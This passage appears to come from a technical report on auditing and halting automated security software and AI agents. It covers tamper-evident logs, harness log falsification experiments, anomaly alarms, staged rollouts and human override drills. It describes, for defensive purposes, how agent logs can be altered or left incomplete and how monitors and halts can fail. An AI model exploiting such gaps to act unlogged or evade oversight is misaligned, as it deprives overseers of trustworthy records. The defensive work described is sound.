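A log can list every action and still be of little use. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows an AI agent queried a database, but not what it asked for or got back. An investigator would know that the query happened but could not judge it.

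### What to store about one block

Suppose the clerk's payroll program updates itself overnight. At 9:00 the antivirus software scores the new version at 93 per cent, above the threshold of 90, and quarantines it. An analyst restores it at 11:00. The clerk complains that the software should never have blocked the update, because the IT department approved it the week before. To answer the complaint, the head of security needs the following items.

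| Item | Entry for this block | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| File or its hash | Hash of the new version, with a copy in quarantine | Whether this was the genuine update or a tampered one |
| Model and rule versions | Model 412, rule set 77 | Whether a faulty update from the antivirus vendor caused the block |
| Score | 93 per cent | Whether this was a close call or a confident mistake |
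| Threshold | 90 per cent | Whether the software applied the approved setting |
| Context | Program started by its updater, no approved change on file | Whether the IT department's approval ever reached the software |
| Action | File quarantined | What somebody has to undo |
| Overrides | Analyst restored the file and exempted its hash | Who reversed the block, and whether it can happen again |
| Time | Blocked at 9:00:04, restored at 11:00:37 | How long the clerk went without the program |
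| Authorisation | Version 6 of the limits, signed by the head of security | Who allowed the software to block programs on this computer |

The context entry settles most of the dispute here. The IT department approved the update, but nobody entered the approval in the antivirus software, which then followed its settings correctly. Kang and colleagues list most of these items for security agents, and would add the other actions the agent considered.

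The software has to copy these values into the record when it acts. If the head of security raises the threshold to 95 at noon, anyone who looks up the setting at 3:00 will conclude that the software blocked a file it should have allowed. The hash identifies the file, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it, so once the last copy is gone, nobody can test the program again.

Nian and colleagues prove that if a log's format has no place for something a rule depends on, nobody can determine from the log whether the system followed the rule, however many events are recorded. A company that never stores thresholds could log 20,000 blocks a day for a year and still be unable to show that any of them met the approved setting.

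A missing item does not prove a violation either. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a fictional firm that claims a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the company. For one email, the firm has lost the hour of the log that would show whether anyone approved it. Zhao calls the result undecidable, because someone may have approved the email. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failing.

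For another email in the example, the agent's chat window recorded that a user clicked to confirm. But the firm's policy required an approval from a separate authorisation server, naming the recipient and the attachment, and that server had no record of one. If the server's log is complete, this one email refutes the firm's claim. Approvals also need to be specific when an agent isolates a server. "Approved by analyst, 2:14" does not establish which server the analyst agreed to isolate, so the approval should name the machine and the action, and a system other than the agent should store it. Even then, the record will not show whether the analyst understood the consequences.

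### Tying a decision to the version that made it

Kang and colleagues want investigators to be able to trace every command to the model, prompt, policy, plug-in and playbook (a scripted response) behind it. Their identifiers refer to an AI bill of materials, an inventory of the parts of an AI system. If ten customers complain on the same morning and all ten blocks came from rule set 77, the vendor can start by checking that rule set.

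A version identifier only helps if somebody has kept the version it identifies. With a cloud antivirus service, the vendor has to keep it. The deployer can ask for an identifier with every verdict and a promise to keep old versions, but it can't reconstruct the vendor's part of a decision by itself.

Even the old model may not reproduce the decision. In the 2017 ransomware outbreak, Microsoft's service blocked the file only after running it in a sandbox. Giving the same file to the earlier models would reproduce only their initial uncertain result, so the record also needs the sandbox result. Large language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so investigators need the original output. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a way to keep such outputs together by storing an agent's whole session as one signed and timestamped package. Stored outputs still can't show whether the software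 would have allowed the payroll program if it had been given information about the approved update. Testing that requires a working copy of the model.

### Detecting alterations with a hash chain

The people who run a log may have reasons to change it, particularly if they also chose the threshold that is under investigation. A tamper-evident log does not stop them, but it lets other people detect the change. The simplest design is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash covers both the new record and the previous hash:

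h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same result. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) uses essentially this formula to describe the classic design, which descends from Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents.

Suppose a log has three entries: the payroll block, an unrelated block and the analyst's restoration of the payroll program. An administrator later changes the score in the first entry from 93 to 99 to make the mistake look harder to avoid. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

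| Entry | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Payroll program blocked | 7c1e | e583 |
| 2. Another program blocked | b04d | 41b7 |
| 3. Payroll program restored | 29fa | d960 |

An auditor who recomputes the first hash gets e583 and sees that it differs from the stored 7c1e. If the administrator replaces 7c1e with e583, the first entry passes, but the second no longer does because its hash depended on 7c1e. The administrator has to replace every later hash as well.

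An administrator who controls the whole log can do that, and the new chain will be consistent. Only someone who kept the original 29fa elsewhere can detect the change. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising AI agents' actions, therefore lets operators fetch the latest hash and store it in a medium that does not allow changes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise says that a log kept on the operator's own systems may reveal some tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator.

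The less often the operator deposits a hash, the more it can rewrite undetected. If a company sends one to its auditor every midnight, an administrator has until midnight to alter the 9:00 entry without detection. Somebody also has to compare the hashes. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator can safely change any entry it knows nobody will check, so a log that nobody examines is not really tamper-evident.

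### Proving that one record belongs to a log of millions

Checking a chain is slow because the auditor cannot skip entries. Crosby and Wallach calculated that proving one randomly chosen event was present in a log of 80 million would take an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes. Their alternative needed about three kilobytes for the same proof.

It uses a Merkle tree. The software hashes each record, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. Changing any record changes the root. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, define the two kinds of hash as follows:

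- record hash = H(0, record)
- pair hash = H(1, left hash, right hash)

The 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record.

Laurie and colleagues give an example with seven records. To prove that the fourth is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of the third record, the hash covering the first two, and the hash covering the last three. The auditor hashes the fourth record and combines the result with the third record's hash to get a hash covering both records. The auditor then combines this with the hash covering the first two records, and combines that result with the hash covering the last three to get the root. If this matches the root the auditor already holds, the fourth record is in the log.

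Each level of the tree roughly doubles the number of records it can hold and adds one hash to the proof. Twenty-four levels can hold about 16.8 million records, so a proof for a log of 10 million needs at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes at 32 bytes each. A vendor could prove to the clerk's employer that the record of the payroll block was in its log without revealing anyone else's records.

A similar proof shows that today's log begins with yesterday's, unchanged. For 10 million records, the proof needs at most 25 hashes. An auditor who stored yesterday's root can check this without reading any records. The operator might still show one version of the log to a regulator and another to customers, so the people who hold roots also need to compare those roots with each other.

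Certificate Transparency applies these methods to certificates, the files that vouch for a website's identity. When somebody submits a certificate, the log immediately returns a signed promise to include it within a fixed time. If the certificate is missing after that time, the promise is evidence against the log's operator. The designers of the 2013 protocol intended browsers to eventually reject certificates without such a promise, which would give website owners a strong reason to log them. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) replaced that protocol but kept the intention.

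A deployer could borrow the idea for high-impact responses by configuring network equipment to isolate a server only after the agent presents a signed receipt from a separate logging service. The agent then could not isolate a server through that equipment without leaving a record. But if the logging service failed during an attack, the agent could not isolate anything. The owner would have to decide whether to allow unlogged action in an emergency, and who should be told about it.

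Speed is not much of an obstacle to keeping these records. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype recorded 1,750 events a second on one processor core, far more than the average of about 116 a second needed for 10 million file checks a day. Nian and colleagues report tests of a system that intercepts an agent's actions, checks them against policy and writes signed, chained records. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, which is negligible when the agent's model takes seconds to respond. That delay matters more for an antivirus check that takes only milliseconds itself, but the software can block the file first and write the record immediately afterwards, although a crash in between would lose the record.

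### False entries and missing ones

A hash chain can't detect information that was already false when it was logged. If an agent isolates a server because of an outdated "non-production" label, it will log that label and every hash will verify. To find the mistake, an investigator needs to know where the label came from and when it was last updated, so the record should include the source and age of important inputs.

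Missing entries are harder to find, because an event the software never wrote down leaves no broken link. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals for this reason. The design protects events that reach the recorder but cannot guarantee that every event does.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested what happens when the software that writes the log is at fault. They studied AI coding agents and their harnesses, the programs that pass messages between a model and its tools and usually also write the log. They made one harness omit the model's reply from its log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The harness's own hash chain verified all 28 false records, but a second log that a separate process kept outside the harness exposed every one.

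In a more realistic test, Dai and colleagues altered 66 records from a new set of runs and compared them with the outside log, using rules fixed beforehand. The comparison caught 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 original records. Human readers who had only the harness's record did much worse on another set. Three people read each record, and a majority of them noticed 37 per cent of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10 per cent of the originals.

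Records can be incomplete without anyone intending to deceive. The widely used harness SWE-agent omitted some of the model's tool requests from 19 of 28 records. For example, when the model made several requests in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues also had language models examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the framework.

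These experiments used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so detection rates may differ for security agents. The hash chain's failure doesn't depend on the task, though, because a harness that writes something false and then hashes it will always produce a valid chain.

Zhao proves more generally that if a forbidden action could happen without changing any independent record, no sound procedure can establish that every action complied. Supporting a claim of perfect compliance requires evidence that nothing is missing from the records, although one well-documented violation is enough to refute it. The proof assumes that the independent records are accurate, and Zhao has not tested the method on a real organisation.

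Security teams often have suitable independent records already. The network equipment can log which machines it cut off, and the login system can log which accounts it suspended. If the agent's log lists 19 isolations in a month and the network equipment lists 20, somebody should investigate the extra one. The agent may have acted without logging it, or a technician using the same account may have isolated the machine by hand. Giving the agent its own account would make it much easier to tell which happened.

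### Sending evidence one way and measuring what arrives

An attacker who takes over a security agent may also be able to reach its log. For high-impact systems, Kang and colleagues recommend a one-way evidence channel, such as a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. The agent's network sends records to a separate store and receives nothing back, so an attacker who controls the agent can't use that connection to read, alter or delete stored records.

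They can still stop sending records or send false ones. Because the store cannot reply, the sender cannot confirm that a record arrived. Numbering the records lets the store detect gaps, and a regular "still running" message distinguishes a period with no records from a broken connection. The channel also does not protect against an administrator on the receiving side, so the store still needs a hash chain or Merkle tree and someone outside who holds the latest hash.

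To measure what survives, Kang and colleagues define evidence completeness (EC) as the fraction of required items that are available when an incident occurs:

EC = required items available / items required

Their default pass mark is 0.95, which an operator can change. For the payroll block, losing one of the nine items in the table would give a score of 8/9, or about 0.89, so the record would fail. But if the deployer divided the same information into 20 smaller items, losing only the threshold would give 0.95, and the record would pass even though nobody could tell whether the software had applied the approved setting.

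The score gives every item equal weight and counts a false entry as available. A deployer could keep it as a general measure of record-keeping but also require that certain items always be present, such as the threshold, the action and the authorisation. The score can also be calculated only for incidents that someone knows about. If the software blocked the program without recording it, nobody would calculate a score for that block unless the clerk complained.

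### How long to keep what

Storage costs are a fairly weak reason to delete these records. If a full record takes two kilobytes, 20,000 blocks a day produce about 15 gigabytes a year. Full records of all 10 million daily checks would take about seven terabytes a year, which a company of that size can afford. The company could instead keep only the hash, verdict, machine and time for files it allowed. It needs at least those because if a vendor discovers on Friday that a file it cleared on Monday was malware, the security team has to find every computer that ran it.

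Privacy is a better reason to delete records. A file's name can reveal an illness or a planned redundancy, and a quarantined document may reveal far more. A log of when an employee opened each program is a detailed record of their working day. An independent second log can double the exposure, so Zhao recommends that it hold only the fields needed to check the claim, with limits on access and retention.

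The deployer can therefore keep some parts of the record longer than others. The full file is the most intrusive, but an investigator may need it to show that a block was mistaken, so the deployer should keep it at least until the deadline for complaints has passed. The score, versions, threshold and authorisation reveal much less about the employee, and the deployer should keep them for as long as anyone can audit or challenge the decision, and at least for any minimum period set by law. The vendor should keep each model for as long as a dispute might require someone to run it. When a complaint arrives, the deployer needs to suspend deletion of all related records, including the vendor's.

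Removing a record from a tamper-evident hash chain breaks the chain, so *aiAuthZ* keeps the record and erases only its sensitive contents. It computes each entry's hash from the decision and a fingerprint of those contents, not from their encrypted form. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted contents, marks the entry as redacted and logs the redaction. The rest of the chain still verifies. *Agent Flight Recorder* also encrypts contents by default and lets the operator disclose events individually.

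A fingerprint can still reveal what the operator erased if the contents are easy to guess. Anyone with the staff directory could hash every name in it and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the contents before hashing prevents this, if the operator keeps the value secret and erases it along with the contents.

Crosby and Wallach offer a method for removing whole entries from a Merkle tree. The operator and auditors agree on what must stay, for example every block that a person overrode, and the software labels those entries as it writes them. The software can later prove that it deleted only entries without the label. In one test, their prototype deleted 98 per cent of a log of four million events, and what remained took up 2.3 per cent of the original space.

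But once an operator deletes part of the tree, it can no longer produce some of the proofs for that part, so auditors must finish checking it before the deletion. The software also has to identify, as it writes entries, which ones will matter later. Nobody knows at 9:00 that the clerk will complain at 9:10, so software that keeps only disputed blocks must hold every block until the deadline for disputing it passes.

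## Alerting people and stopping the system while errors are still spreading

Good records can show afterwards that a faulty rule blocked the payroll program, but by then the rule may have blocked thousands of other harmless files. To limit the damage, someone has to notice the mistake while it is still spreading and be able to stop it. Alerting a person to every block would not work, because many security teams already receive more alerts than they can read.

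### How many alerts security teams receive

No reliable figure exists for how many alerts a typical security team receives each day. *From Hype to ROI* gives a median of roughly 100 a day and nearly 1,000 for the largest organisations, but it cites reports of well over 10,000 and notes that no standard benchmark exists. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) cites a Ponemon Institute study that found an average of 4,330 a day, of which teams investigated 37 per cent. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at one security operations centre, where the daily total ranged from 24,000 to 134,000. The figures probably differ partly because some sources count every alert the software raises, while others count only those left after automatic sorting.

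Only 0.01 per cent of the alerts in Yang and colleagues' data corresponded to true attacks, or between two and 13 a day. Another 27 per cent came from attempted attacks that failed, and 49 per cent correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason. The rules worked as intended in that last group, so those alerts were a nuisance but not technical errors.

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits this result to Axelsson. Suppose a detector examines a million events a day, ten of which are attacks. If it catches all ten and wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, it raises about 1,010 alerts, and 99 per cent of them are false.

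Surveys suggest that the problem is getting worse. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 73 per cent of respondents named false positives as a main challenge, up from 64 per cent a year earlier. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) calculates that a team would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to spend ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts. Companies that sell security products paid for both publications and the Ponemon study, so they had an interest in showing that teams need help. Yang and colleagues' measurements support the same conclusion, though they cover only one centre.

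Analysts often deal with repeated false positives by adding an exclusion, which stops a rule from matching a particular program or folder. *The Exclusion Ratchet* argues that these exclusions accumulate and persist. Each one reduces alerts, but an attacker who uses the excluded program or folder may go unnoticed.

### Patterns that no single block reveals

A deployer or vendor can instead count blocks and alert people when the counts look unusual.

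| Pattern | What it may mean if the software is wrong | What it may mean if the software is right |
|---|---|---|
| Far more blocks per minute than normal | A rule is too broad | Malware is spreading |
| One file blocked on many machines | A rule matches a common program | Somebody has emailed the same malware to everyone |
| Blocks of signed files or parts of the operating system | A rule matches trusted software | An attacker has stolen a signing certificate or altered a system file |
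| A surge just after an update | The update is faulty | The update recognises malware that was already there |

McAfee's antivirus software produced several of these patterns at once on 21 April 2010. After an update, DAT 5958, it misidentified svchost.exe, a part of Windows that runs background services, as a virus named W32/Wecorl.a. The false positive affected computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3 (US-CERT, *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues*, 2010). Marcho (2010), writing for Microsoft, warned that quarantining the file would make a computer restart repeatedly and possibly crash. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors security problems, had received dozens of reports from McAfee users.

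Krebs on Security noted that malware often injects itself into the running svchost process, so antivirus software cannot ignore that process. But the software could refuse to quarantine any copy of the svchost file whose hash matches Microsoft's original. That check would have prevented the damage without anyone having to notice a pattern.

DigiCert issues certificates that computers use to check whether software and websites are genuine. In April 2026 it had to revoke 60 code-signing certificates, several of which criminals had used in a malware campaign. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) explains that Microsoft quickly updated Defender on 30 April with a rule to detect malicious certificates, but that the rule was too broad. It matched two DigiCert root certificates that, according to Notebookcheck, are on virtually every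 Windows computer in use.

Defender quarantined the two certificates as a Trojan. It rated the threat "severe", according to iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups*. Without the certificates, computers could not complete some checks on websites and software. Some administrators spent hours looking for the cause of the resulting failures. Others believed the alert and reinstalled Windows, so the false alert harmed them more than the missing certificates did.

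Sandlund (2026), in *Trojan:Win32/Cerdigent.A!dha*, asked on Microsoft's support forum at 11:33 UTC on 3 May whether the detection was a false positive. At 14:03 another user said that two other companies' security products had raised no alert. At 15:14 a volunteer moderator replied that the latest update fixed the problem. The fix may have been available before users learned of it. Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, told DigiCert's customers that updating Defender should restore the certificates automatically.

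In November 2025, Defender wrongly flagged PowerShell, a standard Windows administration tool, and svchost, the component McAfee had flagged 15 years earlier. York University's *Microsoft Defender false positive detections on PowerShell and svchost* (2025) also attributes this to a faulty update. TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged Google search links* describes another error, in a Microsoft service that checks web links. Microsoft marked that error as resolved on 2 September 2026.

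### A threshold for 14 blocks a minute

The deployer in the running example blocks 20,000 files a day. If these blocks happened independently and at a constant rate, the number per minute would follow a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation, which measures how much the count typically varies, is the square root of its mean. A deployer could set the alarm at five standard deviations above the mean:

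- mean = 20,000 / 1,440 ≈ 13.9 blocks a minute
- standard deviation = √13.9 ≈ 3.7
- threshold = 13.9 + 5 × 3.7 ≈ 33

Under these assumptions, the count would reach 33 by chance about once every eleven weeks, which is a tolerable number of false alarms.

Now suppose that a faulty rule adds 500 wrong blocks a minute. The first minute's count is about 514, so the alarm goes off straight away. The deployer could have the alarm suspend the rule automatically, which would limit the mistakes to about 500. If the alarm only notifies an analyst, who switches the rule off after 15 minutes, the rule makes 7,500 mistakes. If restoring each file by hand takes three minutes, the repairs take 25 hours with the automatic pause and 375 hours without it.

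Fifteen minutes may be optimistic. When Lemon asked organisations how quickly they typically respond to a confirmed threat, only 3 per cent said within seconds, 40 per cent said within minutes and 38 per cent said within hours. Switching off a faulty rule should be simpler than containing an attack, but someone first has to establish that the rule is faulty.

The pause should cover as little of the system as possible. Suspending only the new rule lets through whatever malware that rule would have caught. Suspending the whole antivirus program for the remaining 14 minutes would also let through about 190 malicious files that its other rules would have stopped.

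An alarm based on one-minute counts is poor at detecting smaller errors. A rule that wrongly blocked two files a minute would make about 2,900 mistakes a day, but the count would reach 33 only about once every six days. A daily count would reveal the error much sooner, because five standard deviations above 20,000 is only about 20,700. The deployer should count over several periods, and separately for each rule.

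### Real blocks come in bursts

Few organisations block files at a constant rate. If four-fifths of the 20,000 blocks happened during an eight-hour working day, the average in those hours would be about 33 a minute, and the alarm would go off roughly every other minute. Comparing each minute with the same time on previous working days solves this part of the problem.

It does not solve the rest, because security events tend to cluster. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (Gurjar and Camp, 2026) analyzes two months of alerts from 120 sensors on a US university's network. Critical alerts averaged 5.64 a minute with a standard deviation of 14.26, and the busiest minute had 1,225. Independent events with that average would have a standard deviation of about 2.4. The paper's figures need some caution, because its totals for each severity add up to 368 million alerts while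 its stated overall total is 251 million. Still, a minute with 1,225 alerts would be practically impossible if the alerts were independent and averaged fewer than six a minute.

If file blocks varied as much relative to their average, the standard deviation in the running example would be about 35 instead of 3.7, and the threshold would rise from 33 to about 190. The faulty rule's 514 blocks would still trigger the alarm, but a rule that wrongly blocked 100 files a minute would not. A threshold high enough to ignore ordinary bursts therefore misses some serious errors.

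Gurjar and Camp also trained a model to warn when the alert rate would enter its top 5 per cent within the next half hour. For critical alerts, about 94 per cent of the warnings were correct, and the model caught about 93 per cent of the cases it should have. A security team could use such warnings to call in more analysts. But the current alert rate was by far the most useful input, so some of this success may come from recognising surges that had already begun. Past traffic also can't be used to predict that a vendor is about to release a faulty update.

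A sudden rise in blocks could come from a good new rule as well as a faulty one. *Burstiness of Intrusion Detection Process* (Harang and Kott, 2017) examined analysts' reports of confirmed infections on five organisations' networks. On three of the networks, the reports were clearly more clustered in time than independent events would be. The other two had the fewest reports, 51 and 77, which may have been too few to tell. Harang and Kott suggest that analysts gradually learn to recognise a new kind of malware and then quickly find several infections that had been there for some time. Software with a good new rule might likewise find several old infections at once.

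### When the pause itself is the mistake

Suppose that the 500 extra blocks a minute come from a real worm. An automatic pause would switch off the rule that was stopping it, and over the next 14 minutes the worm could make 7,000 more attempts that the rule would have blocked. An attacker who knew the threshold could also trigger the pause by sending hundreds of harmless files that match a rule, then send malware that the same rule would have caught. Gurjar and Camp also warn that attackers may deliberately create bursts to strain a defence. By Ghanem's criteria, an owner should protect the pause from manipulation because it changes what the system can detect.

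To make this harder, the pause can depend on which files the software is blocking as well as how many. A valid signature is some evidence that a file is harmless, but criminals can obtain signing certificates, as they did in the DigiCert case. The file's history is better evidence. If a file has been on 50,000 of a company's computers for a year and the software starts blocking it minutes after an update, the update is probably wrong. An attacker would have needed a year to fake that history. This test would have worked well for svchost.exe and the DigiCert certificates. It would not help the payroll clerk, whose program had updated itself the night before and had no history.

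During the pause, the software could keep some protection in place by going back to the previous version of the rule or holding unfamiliar files until an analyst looks at them. It should alert an analyst as soon as the pause begins, and the pause should end after a fixed time unless the analyst extends it. The analyst then has to make one decision about the rule instead of 7,500 decisions about files.

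### Releasing an update in stages

A staged release sends an update to a small group of machines first and to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the deployer has 73,000 machines and sends the faulty rule to 1 per cent of them, or 730. The rule now makes about five wrong blocks a minute, so if an analyst takes 15 minutes to stop it, it makes about 75. When the rule went to every machine and an automatic pause stopped it after one minute, it made 500. A staged release can therefore do less harm than a full release, even if a person takes much longer to stop it than an automatic pause would.

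The deployer has to count blocks separately for the test group. Five extra blocks a minute would raise the company's total from 14 to 19, usually well below the alarm threshold. But among the 730 test machines, blocks would rise from about one every seven minutes to five every minute. The test group also has to include every kind of machine the company uses. Testing McAfee's 2010 update only on computers without Windows XP Service Pack 3 would probably have found nothing wrong.

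Staging a new rule also delays protection. In the 2017 ransomware outbreak, Microsoft took about 14 minutes to start blocking the file. Testing the block on a few machines for 15 minutes first would have roughly doubled that time for everyone else. The vendor has to weigh the malware that gets through during the delay against the chance that the new rule is faulty.

The security company CrowdStrike was already releasing some updates in stages before it caused a worldwide outage on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* describes how new versions of its sensor, the program that runs on customers' computers, went first to its own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty update was a different kind, called Rapid Response Content, which changes what the sensor looks for without changing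 the sensor itself. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, such updates did not go through the same tests and reviews as software updates.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of rule, introduced in February 2024, that had 21 input fields when the sensor supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first rules of this type accepted anything in the 21st field. One of the new rules on 19 July required a specific value there. The program that checks updates before release treated the rule as if the sensor supplied 21 values, and approved it. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it read beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

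Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the update was available for 78 minutes and that more than eight million devices crashed. The software did not mistake anything for a threat, but vendors distribute detection rules in much the same way, so a rule that blocks harmless files could spread just as fast. An alarm that only counted blocks would not have helped in the CrowdStrike outage, because a crashed computer cannot report anything. The vendor also needs to count the machines that are still in contact and pause the release if many of them lose contact.

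CrowdStrike then corrected the number of inputs and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading it. It also began testing every new rule instead of relying on tests of the first rule of each type. CrowdStrike now sends Rapid Response Content to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, waiting between them to collect data. It expects this to limit surges of false positives as well as crashes. Customers can choose where and when to install these updates.

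CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists the new test procedures and the extra release stages as complete by 6 August. This is the company's own account, although it had hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code. Customer control over updates also has a drawback, because a customer who delays every update by a day is exposed to new malware for a day longer.

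### Rolling back and halting

Withdrawing a bad update protects machines that have not yet received it but does not repair those that have. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) shows that recovery took days. By the evening of 24 July, more than 97 per cent of the usual number of Windows sensors were online. By 29 July the figure was about 99 per cent, which was within normal weekly variation.

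McAfee's 2010 error also took more than one step to undo. Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* explains that McAfee released a small extra file to suppress the faulty detection, after which users could restore svchost.exe from quarantine. According to ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix*, McAfee also released a repair tool and told anyone who saw the detection not to restart their computer before following the instructions. Quarantine is normally easy to reverse, but here the software had quarantined a file the computer needed to work properly.

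Some organisations had to improvise a way to stop the error. The University of Houston's *False positive detection of w32/wecorl.a in McAfee 5958 DAT* told users to temporarily turn off McAfee's automatic updates. This kept the faulty update off machines that did not yet have it, but it would also have blocked the correction and any protection against new malware. Blocking only the faulty version would avoid this problem.

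Kang and colleagues want deployers to rehearse the rollback for every reversible action and to suspend the agent's authority if a rehearsal fails or takes too long. Deployers of antivirus software would learn much more from rehearsing with an essential system file than with an ordinary document. They could quarantine the file on a spare computer and check whether anyone can restore it remotely.

They also require at least two independent ways for a qualified person to halt an agent. In their account-lockout example, the supervisor cannot stop the agent if reaching the halt button requires one of the accounts the agent mistakenly revoked. Either an emergency account that the agent cannot revoke or a switch that cuts the agent's connection to the login system would solve this. Kang and colleagues add that halting must reduce the agent's authority without creating new ways in for attackers,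 which is a real risk with powerful emergency accounts.

### The chance that a person intervenes in time

A halt button is of little use if nobody qualified is likely to press it in time. Kang and colleagues propose measuring this as a probability:

P_int(s, t) = Pr[qualified override within τ_O | s, t]

Here, s is the agent's control state (such as advisory or reversible), t is the time, and τ_O is the longest acceptable delay before someone overrides the agent. The probability estimate would come from records of how quickly people acknowledge alerts, how often the override channel is available, and whether qualified staff are on call.

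They do not explain how to combine these figures, but a simple approach is to multiply them. Suppose that the override channel works 99 per cent of the time, a qualified person is on call 95 per cent of the time, and that person responds within the limit in 80 per cent of cases. The probability of a timely override is then 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 0.75. If only 30 per cent of responses are fast enough at night, it falls to about 0.28, and the owner might reasonably give the agent less authority at night. Multiplying assumes that the failures are independent. In an emergency, the same network fault could disable the override channel and flood the analyst with alerts, so the true probability may be lowest when an override is most needed.

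Kang and colleagues also measure override latency, the time a person takes to override the agent. A deployer passes this part of their audit if 95 per cent of overrides arrive within the time limit and two people have approved every high-impact action that requires dual approval. Real overrides are rare, so most of the evidence has to come from drills. To be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of overrides would be fast enough, a company would need 59 successful drills in a row, which would take almost five years at one a month. The drills should be unannounced, since people respond faster when they expect an alarm.

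A good score does not mean a person can prevent the agent's actions. In the migration scenario, Kang and colleagues count the override as fast enough, although the agent had already isolated the server. For file blocking, the chance that a person prevents a particular block is close to zero, while the chance that someone stops a faulty rule within 15 minutes might be 75 per cent. An owner who reports only the 75 per cent overstates people's control, so owners should report the two probabilities separately.

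The time limit should depend on how much harm the owner will accept. Staff will nearly always meet a limit based on how long they usually take, even if it allows too much harm. Rules for automated trading set deadlines for some alerts, but Kang and colleagues leave the limit to the operator. Suppose the head of security will accept at most 1,000 wrong blocks from any one faulty rule. If a rule makes 500 a minute, a person has two minutes to stop it, and an analyst who needs 15 minutes will be too late. If the rule is running on only 1 per cent of machines, it makes five wrong blocks a minute, and the analyst has more than three hours.

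## Reviewing and auditing decisions after they take effect

An alarm that counts blocks will catch a rule that suddenly stops 500 harmless files a minute, but not the 100 mistaken blocks a day in the running example. One comes about every 14 minutes, among nearly 200 correct blocks. To find them, people have to check logged blocks afterwards.

This asynchronous review runs in a cycle. Reviewers select some blocks, judge each one independently of the software, and estimate how often the software is wrong. They then look for the cause of each mistake, change a rule or a limit, and check that the change worked.

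In the payroll case, restoring the program and exempting its hash fixed one block but not the cause, which is that the IT department's approvals do not reach the antivirus software. The software may also block next month's update, which will have a different hash. Passing approvals to the software automatically would fix the problem for every approved update. Before making such a change, the deployer can replay last month's records to see how many known mistakes it would have prevented and how much malware it would have let through.

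### What 300 reviews can show

Suppose that reviewers pick 300 of the day's 20,000 blocks at random and spend three minutes on each, which takes 15 hours. If 0.5 per cent of all blocks are mistaken, the chance that the sample contains at least one mistake is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^300 ≈ 0.78

On about two days in nine, then, the reviewers would find nothing, although the software had made its usual 100 mistakes. To see what a clean sample does establish, the head of security can ask how high the error rate could be before a clean sample became a one-in-20 event:

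(1 − u)^300 = 0.05, so u ≈ 0.01

The 95 per cent upper bound is therefore about 1 per cent, or 200 wrong blocks a day. She can say that the software probably makes no more than that, but not that it makes none.

A sample with a few mistakes in it is not much more informative. If reviewers find three mistakes in 300 blocks, their best estimate is 1 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2 to 2.9 per cent, or 40 to 580 wrong blocks a day. If thirty days of samples contained 45 mistakes in 9,000 blocks, the plausible range would shrink to about 70 to 130 a day. That assumes the software stayed the same all month, which is doubtful because vendors often update their rules.

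Checking whether a change worked can take even longer. Reviewers would need about 9,400 blocks from before the change and as many from after it, a month of sampling on each side, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the error rate had halved from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent. If the change affects only one rule, they can sample that rule's blocks instead. If the rule used to be wrong one time in five, 100 of its blocks should include about 20 mistakes before the change and hardly any after a successful repair.

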